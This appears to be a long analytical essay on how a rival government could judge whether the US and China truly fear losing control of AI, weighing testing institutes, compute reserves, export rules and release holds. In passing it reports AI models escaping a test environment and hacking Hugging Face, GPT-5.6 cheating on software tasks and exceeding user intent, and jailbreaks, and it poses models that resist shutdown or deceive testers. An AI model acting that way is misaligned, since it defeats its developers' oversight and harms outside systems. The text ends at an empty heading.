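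The executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to design secret tests of models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought this duplicated the centre's work, according to the Journal. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the other agencies and to publish its research where possible. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, pointed out that the centre's reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By stopping publication, the White House therefore gave up a useful tool against a foreign competitor. This makes its stated worry about misuse a little more believable, although agencies competing for responsibilities also have reasons to silence one another.

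Staffing decisions elsewhere also suggest that the government was not greatly alarmed. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. A government very worried about what AI models could do to computer networks would probably have been rebuilding CISA, though the NSA could do much of the testing itself.

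### Higher priority or lost independence

In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

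The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials told the AP anonymously that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. This may be the arrangement The Information described, or a looser version of it.

Some people think working closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. On this reading, the White House took charge because testing had become too important to leave to the Commerce Department. Rogue AI agents had breached several companies in the summer, so officials had a new reason to want test results quickly. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

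Critics worry that political appointees could alter or bury the centre's findings to please the AI industry. The worry is greater because the arrangement is informal, and outsiders have no published rule to check who may change a report. Publication has also paused, so outsiders cannot compare the centre's findings with the White House's account of them.

The centre's resources support the critics' interpretation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and several employees have left. It still had no permanent director in November, and probably would have had one if the White House had made it a priority. In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to the more prominent post of "AI czar", but according to Reuters, Clayton's task is to coordinate efforts to maintain American leadership in AI.

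Neither reading settles whether the administration fears losing control of AI. A president who feared it might want to see alarming test results but keep them out of the newspapers, and so might a president who was worried only about the stock market. Chinese analysts could learn more by watching whether a bad result ever delays a model.

The centre could not order such a delay itself. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society briefing from June 2026, finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for decisions about releasing models. The White House can still act when it wants to. In June it cited security concerns and forced Anthropic to disable a new model, as Sy and Hudgins reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. An official with the power to stop a release on safety grounds would be stronger evidence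 that the government fears losing control of AI than an occasional intervention by the president's staff, because the official could act when the president would rather not.

### China's AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's nearest counterpart to the American centre, has famous members but very little organisation of its own. It debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside an international AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it also advises the government.

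Several of its leading figures have warned of extreme dangers. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves, and would be eliminated unless they did something about it. Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in a 2024 interview quoted by MIRI that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants.

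Yao, Xue and Zeng all said these things before CnAISDA existed, so they are unlikely to have adopted their views to suit it. But a government that was only pretending to fear losing control of AI would also want sincere spokesmen, because they are more convincing than actors. Their sincerity is therefore poor evidence about the government that supports them, and what it lets them do is better evidence.

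In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's address and phone number were at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in Chinese, which Singer and colleagues think may reflect what each audience wants to hear. Later that year, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same researchers in AI Frontiers, found the same lack of staff and money. But it also reported that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning body, had publicly confirmed that the government backed CnAISDA.

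Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it could make a company hand over a model, let alone stop a release. On the scale, it ranks as a named body without its own staff.

Diplomacy alone can explain such a body. Other governments left China out when they founded their network of AI safety institutes, and CnAISDA gave Beijing a claim to a seat, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. Singer and colleagues believe that the experts are genuinely worried, but think the government probably gave its support mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

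Some of the member institutions are more substantial. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, have staff who test models, and in 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published an analysis of extreme risks that used methods similar to British and American ones. The Beijing institute that Zeng directs also appears to test Chinese models. China therefore has people who might notice that a model was escaping control. It was less clear whom they could tell, because in June 2026, according to Asia Society, Beijing still had no body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

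Yao, Xue and Zeng do not appear to have gained posts with power over AI companies since CnAISDA's launch. Yao runs an institute and a college at Tsinghua, Xue leads a policy institute there, and Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. Advisers can still matter in China, where academics often bring new ideas to senior officials. Singer and colleagues suggest the group may have influenced what Xi told the Politburo about AI in April 2025.

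Yao's lack of a promotion is also weaker evidence than it looks. He is 79, well past the age at which Chinese officials normally retire, and few governments put a computer science professor in charge of a ministry. A better test is whether younger officials who share these views rise in the ministries or the party. Foreign analysts will be able to check the names on the new Central Committee, which the party is due to choose in 2027.

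The American centre ranks higher on the scale than CnAISDA, but the current administration inherited it, so the decision to create it is evidence about what Biden's officials believed. Trump's officials kept it, signed new testing agreements, stopped its public reports and left it without a permanent director. Xi's government was in power when CnAISDA began and is responsible for both its existence and its weakness.

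### Travel limits and factional dismissals

Governments sometimes burden AI researchers for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the American government would detain them as bargaining chips. A few weeks later The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company was holding their passports.

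Travel limits make researchers miss conferences and foreign collaborators, and talented people may avoid an employer that takes their passports, but a government would accept these losses to protect any valuable technology. A state that is only staging fear of losing control has almost as much reason to impose the limits as a sincere one, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same would be true if Washington barred engineers at OpenAI or Google from visiting China. Travel limits might even count slightly against such fear if they stopped safety researchers from comparing methods with foreign colleagues. A rule that kept model builders at home but let safety researchers go abroad would be stronger evidence of that fear.

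Dismissals are just as easy to misread. In February 2025, the month CnAISDA debuted, China replaced its industry minister, Jin Zhuanglong, whose ministry oversees much of the AI industry. Jin had already disappeared from public view, and press reports linked him to a corruption investigation, but anyone looking for a change in AI policy could have connected his removal to CnAISDA's debut.

A change of officials in Washington in November 2026 was similarly easy to misread. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had taken over from Cairncross as national cyber director. Cairncross had helped to stop the testing centre's public reports, so an analyst in Beijing might see his departure as a victory for AI safety. But he had also clashed with the Treasury Secretary,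 Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), so personal rivalry could explain the change equally well. Analysts can partly test these explanations by watching whether Davies lets the centre publish again. If she does, policy may have played a part in the change, and if she does not, the quarrel is the more likely cause.

### Personnel changes that would be hard to explain without fear

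The most persuasive appointment would go to someone with a record of warning about loss of control. The post would have a fixed term and the legal power to stop a national champion's model for resisting shutdown or deceiving its testers. The appointment would be far more persuasive if the official used that power and kept the job. Fear of hackers or spies would not explain stopping a model on those grounds, and a state faking concern about losing control would have little reason to accept the setback. Neither government is known to have made such an appointment.

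Even then, the choice of company would matter. A government may use safety as an excuse to punish a company it dislikes, and the Trump administration was already quarrelling with Anthropic when it forced the company to disable its model. Chinese regulators likewise halted Ant Group's share sale in 2020, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. It would be stronger evidence of real fear if an official stopped a model from a company that the leadership favours.

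A dismissal could be nearly as strong evidence if a government removed a well-connected laboratory director for hiding that a model had copied itself to other computers. If the government announced the reason, a rival would have to consider whether the director was a scapegoat or had lost a factional fight. Those explanations would be less plausible if the government concealed the reason and the rival found it in an intercepted personnel file, because officials who invent a pretext normally want somebody to hear it.

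Of the evidence a rival could realistically find, quiet transfers of specialists may be the best sign that a government really fears losing control of AI. Both governments employ a limited number of people who can break into well-defended computer systems, and both want them for espionage. A spy agency that secretly moved fifty of them to work on containing its own country's models would lose intelligence every week. The secrecy means the move would not be meant to impress foreign governments, and the agency would soon have to justify the loss to its own leaders.

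## Computing power set aside for safety work

Specialists who study how to contain AI models need chips for their experiments. They may train a model to misbehave, run it thousands of times and check whether their safeguards catch the misbehavior. Chips in use for these experiments are unavailable for training a company's next product or answering customers' questions. A government that reserves chips for this research when its companies are short of them therefore accepts some disadvantage in the AI race. A government that was only pretending to fear losing control of AI would rather avoid that disadvantage.

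Reserved computing power could therefore be an index of fear, but much depends on whether a safety team has used it. Announcing a reserve is only a promise. Even after the government assigns machines or chip-hours to the team, an administrator can lend the chips to someone else until the team runs its experiments. So neither an announcement nor an allocation proves that other work lost computing power.

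### What ten thousand chips cost

Reserving 10,000 chips for a year, or 87.6 million chip-hours, would cost a government about $175 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Rents are now higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October prices for the H100, an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Newer chips cost far more to rent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

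| Chip and price | Rent per hour | 10,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $2.00 | $175 million |
| H100, actual transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $240 million |
| H100, advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $309 million |
| B200, implied price, November 2026 | $9.52 | $834 million |

Even the largest of these sums is small for the United States, which spends more than $2 billion a day on its armed forces, and China could also afford it easily. Either government might pay it without fearing AI if it expected the reserve to persuade its rival to slow down.

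A reserve's share of the country's chips is more informative. Suppose one country has 2 million chips and another has 100,000, all of them in use. A reserve of 10,000 chips costs both countries the same rent, but it takes up 0.5% of the first country's capacity and 10% of the second's. A training run that would have taken 90 days on all of a country's chips will take about 11 hours longer in the first country and ten days longer in the second.

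Reserving even a large share of computing power may be little sacrifice if nobody else could have used the chips. Some may be waiting for an electricity connection, and others may be too old for the newest models. An analyst should find out which project, if any, would otherwise have used them. A reserve that delayed a national champion's next model is much better evidence of fear than one that delayed nothing. The evidence is stronger still if the government kept the reserve after a rival had released a superior model, because that is when the company would most want its chips back.

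Old chips can still be valuable to companies. The rent on an H100 rose by 22% in the month to 7 September 2026 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), apparently because companies could not get enough newer chips.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known promise of computing power for safety came from a company. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

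The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen anonymous people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). It got a much smaller amount in a budget that the company revised every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

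The team's access to chips also depended on office politics. Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders, had voted in November 2023 to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, though one said it had existed from the start. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. A ministry's safety team could also lose its computing power if the official who backed it lost influence.

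The promise was also hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The words "secured to date" tied the promise to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Even if the company had handed over the full 20% at once, that share would have fallen to 2.5% once its total capacity had doubled three times.

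OpenAI later described the promise more broadly. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, a group of US senators asked OpenAI what percentage of its computing resources went to AI safety research, if not 20%. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise of 20% for "safety-related research over multiple years". Altman then wrote of "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post reproduced by NDTV.

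The original announcement said many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could argue that it never promised all the chips to Superalignment. But the announcement also distinguished the new team's work from OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current products. Under Altman's wording, the company could count computing power it would have spent on those problems anyway.

A government could make a vague promise to set aside computing power for safety work whether or not it feared losing control of AI. If it named the team that would get the computing power, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours each quarter, outsiders would at least know what to check.

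### What counts as safety research

Much safety research also improves products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to favour the kinds of answers people rate highly, began partly as a way to align AI with human intentions. It then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. Such a system might well have been able to do other AI research too, so OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still moved faster towards more powerful models.

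These benefits reduce the real cost of a reserve. If $240 million worth of computing produces improvements worth $200 million to a national champion, the country has given up only $40 million. A government that does not fear AI might accept that loss just to appear concerned.

The word "safety", like *anquan* in Chinese, can also cover work unrelated to losing control of AI. A Chinese ministry could truthfully count chips that train a filter for politically sensitive answers as safety computing, and an American agency could do the same with chips that test whether a model helps hackers. Experiments on whether models resist shutdown, copy themselves or hide their abilities from testers are much more specific evidence that a government fears losing control.

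Outsiders can seldom tell which kind of experiment is running. They can estimate a country's stock of chips from sales records and customs data, and satellites can photograph data centres and their cooling equipment. But 10,000 H100s draw only about 7 megawatts at full power, before cooling, less than 1% of the demand of a one-gigawatt complex. Power use may show whether machines are busy, and its pattern over time may help distinguish training a model from serving customers, but a safety experiment can resemble either.

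Records inside the data centre would be more useful. Scheduling software normally logs who ran each job, on which machines and for how long. An inspector could compare these logs with the budget to see whether the safety team received its allocation, and with electricity meter readings to see whether the machines were working. Refused requests are also worth examining, because at OpenAI they would have shown that the team wanted more chips and could not get them. Low usage alone would not have shown this.

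Users can label any job "safety", so a log alone doesn't prove that the computing power went to safety work. Inspectors would have to read the code and rerun a random sample of jobs to confirm that the code produced the stored results. They could do this on an isolated machine inside the data centre, so no model weights would leave the building. Neither the United States nor China is known to let foreign inspectors do this. A rival's spies might steal the logs instead, and the stolen logs would be good evidence if the government had not expected the theft.

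### What governments have set aside

Britain has made the clearest public commitments. In 2023 the UK government promised "priority access" to two new public supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn, for its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. It mentioned the dangers of biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are mainly forms of misuse. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) went further and promised to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for the institute. The roadmap's summary makes the same guarantee to a unit that supports British AI companies, and gives no number of chips for either. There appears to be no public figure for how much computing power the institute has used.

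Other users want the same machines. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, according to the OECD, and could supply about 48 million chip-hours a year if they all ran constantly. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups asked for more than 67 million in three months. The institute's use of the chips therefore probably leaves some start-ups without them. This sacrifice will shrink if Britain expands its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, as planned, unless the institute's allocation also grows.

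Britain has also helped outside researchers get computing power for alignment research, which is much closer to the problem of losing control. In July 2025 the UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud credits (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). At October 2026 prices, that would rent about 275 H100s for a year. The credits came from Amazon's cloud business, not from the state, so they are weak evidence of how much the British government would give up.

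Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have published how much computing power, if any, it reserves for research on losing control of AI. The American testing centre could rent only about 400 H100s for a year with its entire $10 million budget. It may also borrow machines from other agencies or test models on their developers' computers, so its budget does not strictly limit the computing power it can use. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory must use some chips for its safety tests, but the number is not public.

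A rival can infer little from the lack of figures, because even a government that feared losing control of AI might hide its allocations to avoid revealing how much computing power it had and what its laboratories were working on.

### Scarcity and the November 2026 rule

Reserving the same amount of computing power can be a greater sacrifice when chips become harder to replace. Chinese companies had avoided some American export restrictions by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

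Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that officials want to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sellers need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

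The licence requirement for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad starts at clusters equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The article also reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

Before the rule, a Chinese company that gave 5,000 H100s to safety researchers could have rented replacements in Malaysia for about $120 million a year. Now it would need a licence to rent them, which Washington may well refuse, so giving up the chips might make its next model smaller or delay it. If Beijing ordered the company to give them up anyway, that would be stronger evidence that it fears losing control of AI than the same order would have been in October.

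Analysts would still have to check where the chips were. Chinese safety researchers can apparently rent a cluster outside China, just below the threshold, without a licence for about $18 million a year, which leaves every chip in China free for other work. A company may also have too few chips left to train a frontier model but enough for safety experiments. Beijing could then claim that it had deliberately reserved those chips for safety, when the real reason was the shortage that is already delaying Chinese models.

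Because chips are scarce in China, the lack of a reserve for safety work is also weaker evidence that the government is unafraid. Even if it feared losing control of AI, it might decide that it could not spare any chips while American companies had so many more.

American companies may find chips easier to replace than Chinese companies do. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, although EconoTimes reported that same week that H100 rents were rising. If chips become plentiful outside China, the US government will have to set aside many more of them for safety work than the Chinese government to make an equal sacrifice.

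The rule itself is weak evidence that the US government fears losing control of AI. It slows Chinese training without slowing American training, so a government that cared only about winning the race would have had just as much reason to issue it.

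## Delays imposed on a country's own leading AI companies

A government gives up much more by delaying one of its own leading AI companies than by slowing a rival country's. The company loses revenue, the country may lose part of its lead in AI, and the officials responsible lose support in the industry. Rivals can usually see the delay, because customers are waiting for the model, but they have a much harder time seeing why the government ordered it.

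### What a 30-day hold costs

Suppose a company earns $17 billion a quarter and a new model would add 10% to that. The model is finished, but the government holds it back for 30 days. Taking a quarter as 90 days, the company loses about

$17 billion × 10% × 30/90 = $0.57 billion

The formula leaves out customers who switch providers. If 2% of the company's business moved to a competitor for a year, the company would lose another $1.36 billion, more than twice the cost of the delay itself. But the formula overstates the loss if customers wait and buy more later, or if the company has too few chips to serve them anyway.

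The company bears most of this loss, but an analyst needs to know how much the government loses. If half of the $0.57 billion would have been profit, taxed at the American federal rate of 21%, the government would lose only about $60 million, which would hardly deter a president. A delay hurts the government more by reducing the country's lead and the company's goodwill.

If the best foreign competitor is six months behind, a 30-day hold on release cuts a company's market lead to five months. The hold may reduce its research lead much less, because its engineers can keep using the model to write code and prepare the model's successor. Stopping the company from training the model or using it internally would slow research as well.

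The activity a government restricts can also indicate which danger it fears. Outside hackers can misuse a model only if they have access to it, so a government that fears them will restrict who may use it. But a model can escape its developer's control before it has any customers, as several did during tests in the summer of 2026. A government that feared this would want to restrict training and testing inside the company. It might also delay release, since release puts many more copies of the model to work, but that alone would not address the danger before release.

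A government that delays its leading AI companies risks losing their goodwill, and the value of that goodwill is hard to estimate. These companies finance political campaigns, build data centres that politicians like to open, and can publicly blame the government if a foreign competitor overtakes them. A government that has promised its voters dominance in AI also has to explain why it is slowing down the country's leading company.

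The absence of delays is weaker evidence than their presence, because a government that fears losing control of AI may still race while its rival does.

### The hold on GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model before launch, the first time it had made such a request of an American AI company. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to release the model in stages, but it had not expected to need government approval for each customer.

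The White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser made the request, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 24 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told employees the same day that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026).

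Officials cited security. A source told Axios that they stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability (a comparison with Anthropic's Mythos) and that they wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards.

On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies. The announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), calls the arrangement a "short-term step" that should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

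The Commerce Department's testing centre then examined the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, names Lutnick, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, as the senior officials involved. Late on 7 July OpenAI announced a general release, which followed on 9 July. The limited preview had lasted 13 days. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

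OpenAI and the White House disagree about whether the government imposed anything. OpenAI said that it had received a green light from the government. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. No law required OpenAI to wait. But the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models off the market two weeks before the preview began, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. OpenAI's public objection is also evidence that the hold was not its own idea.

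The White House's denial makes it less likely that the delay was staged. An administration that had delayed GPT-5.6 to convince foreigners of its fear would have wanted the credit, but this one said the timing was up to the company. The denial may have been meant for investors or Republicans who dislike regulation. Either way, officials probably held the model back because something about it worried them.

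### Why the June holds point to hackers

Most of the safeguards in OpenAI's announcement defend against misuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited requests, built classifiers that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews it, and checks the accounts of suspicious users. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The search used more than 700,000 chip-hours, measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips, or about 80 of those chips running for a year.

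The administration treated Anthropic more harshly, but on terms that suggest the same fear. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it considered minor and which Amazon had reportedly discovered (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*). A ban on foreigners makes sense as a defence against spies and hackers, but it would do nothing about a model that escaped its developer's control while an American was using it.

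Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after developing a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government". Fortune (2026) took this to mean alignment with American interests, and Lutnick may have meant only that the agencies agreed. An analyst in Beijing who searched American statements for the word "alignment" might instead read it as concern about models that disobey their developers. "Approve" is also hard to reconcile with the White House's statement a week later that it grants no permission.

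Officials also had reason to worry about whether GPT-5.6 would do only what people asked. OpenAI found in its own safety tests that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended on programming tasks. The Center for AI Safety reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. Neither finding amounts to a loss of control, and the published accounts of the talks don't mention either as a reason for the hold. The omission is only weak evidence that officials were unconcerned, because some of Altman's unnamed changes may have dealt with these problems.

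The administration's response to an incident in July is stronger evidence of how much it fears losing control. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was much closer to a loss of control than a jailbreak is, yet the White House at first monitored the incident, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. There is no public sign that it ordered OpenAI to stop training. In public, it left the company to decide how to respond, although it had earlier forced a model off the market over a jailbreak. Officials may have demanded more in private, since the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures by August, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

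Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese analyst starts with a 30% belief that the United States sincerely fears losing control of AI. The analyst estimates that 60% of sincere states would hold back a model because of its hacking skills, and that 50% of states only staging the fear would do the same. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so the hold on GPT-5.6 raises the analyst's belief to 34%. If the hold had instead followed a test in which the model evaded shutdown, and 30% of sincere states but only 2% of staging ones would ever impose such a hold, the ratio would be 15 and the belief would rise from 30% to 87%.

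### The voluntary review window

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June called for a standing arrangement for such reviews. Its text, in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, on the basis of the model's hacking abilities.
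3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The window need not delay release, because a company can hand over a model while still finishing its own tests. It delays release by the full 30 days only if the model is otherwise ready when the company hands it over.

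An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with AI executives invited to the Oval Office, but cancelled at short notice. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. Some in the industry had wanted a window of only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

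The table applies the earlier formula to each of these periods. It gives the cost to the imaginary company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, not the actual losses of OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Period | Days | Cost to the imaginary company |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | 13 | $0.25 billion |
| Review window that some in the industry wanted | 14 | $0.26 billion |
| Fable 5 offline | 19 | $0.36 billion |
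| Review window in the signed order | 30 | $0.57 billion at most |
| Review window in the May draft | 90 | $1.70 billion at most |

The draft's opponents cut the longest possible delay by two-thirds but changed little else. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, calls the shorter window a minor win for the industry and says the two versions are substantially the same. The administration evidently wanted a review enough to disappoint several allies, but it accepted a voluntary one.

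The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This too suggests that hackers were the main concern, because defenders against outside attacks need good tools as soon as possible. A government that feared the models themselves would have more reason to keep them away from water and power systems until it knew how to stop them.

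### New models and British testers

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico for the request. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

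The request delays a safety check rather than a product, so it has little effect on the companies. If the US government fears losing control of AI, the delay could work against it, because experienced British testers might notice a fault that the Americans had missed. An administration that was very worried about models escaping would probably want both teams to start at once, though the delay matters little if the American review takes only a few days. The official's explanation fits a government that wants to repair its own networks before more people learn what a new model can break into. The request is therefore slight evidence against a fear of losing control, and better evidence of a fear of hacking.

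### Registration and open weights in China

Since 15 August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a company whose service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities before public release. Baidu, China's leading search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when it had official approval. Baidu was still improving the chatbot for part of that time, but the wait was many times longer than either American hold in June 2026, and it came when ChatGPT was already famous around the world.

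The rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies test their chatbots with long lists of politically sensitive questions. A delay under these rules is good evidence that Beijing will hold back its leading companies to protect its political control, but poor evidence that it fears losing control of AI, especially since the rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese laboratory could train a model that resisted shutdown and run it on its own computers without having to register it under these rules.

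A government that feared losing control of AI would worry more about open weights, because nobody can switch off every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. In July 2026 the media reported that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open models. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, thinks it unclear whether the discussion came from worry about models' behaviour or about Chinese technology and know-how leaking abroad.

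A government could ban companies from publishing model weights because it fears losing control of AI or because it fears leaks to other countries, since anyone can copy published weights across a border. The exemptions would better indicate its motive. If it were worried about leaks, it could let companies publish older models whose methods foreigners already know. If it feared losing control, it would be more likely to exempt models that had passed tests of whether people could stop them, however advanced their design.

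Xi has so far kept supporting open source. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, takes Xi's Shanghai speech to mean that China isn't ready to give it up, partly because free Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Moonshot timed the announcement of its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference where Xi warned about loss of control, so there was no sign of a hold on new models then. But Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules about what companies may publish. Even without such rules, some companies may stop publishing their best models because they need the revenue to pay for training, and a foreign observer could easily mistake that for official caution.

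Beijing may support open weights and still fear losing control of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor, says that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones. A government that fears losing control can still sensibly let companies publish models that are too weak to escape anyone's control. This explanation becomes less convincing as Chinese models approach the frontier, so the same policy would be stronger evidence that Beijing is unafraid in 2027 than it was in 2023.

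### Safety results for 857 Chinese models

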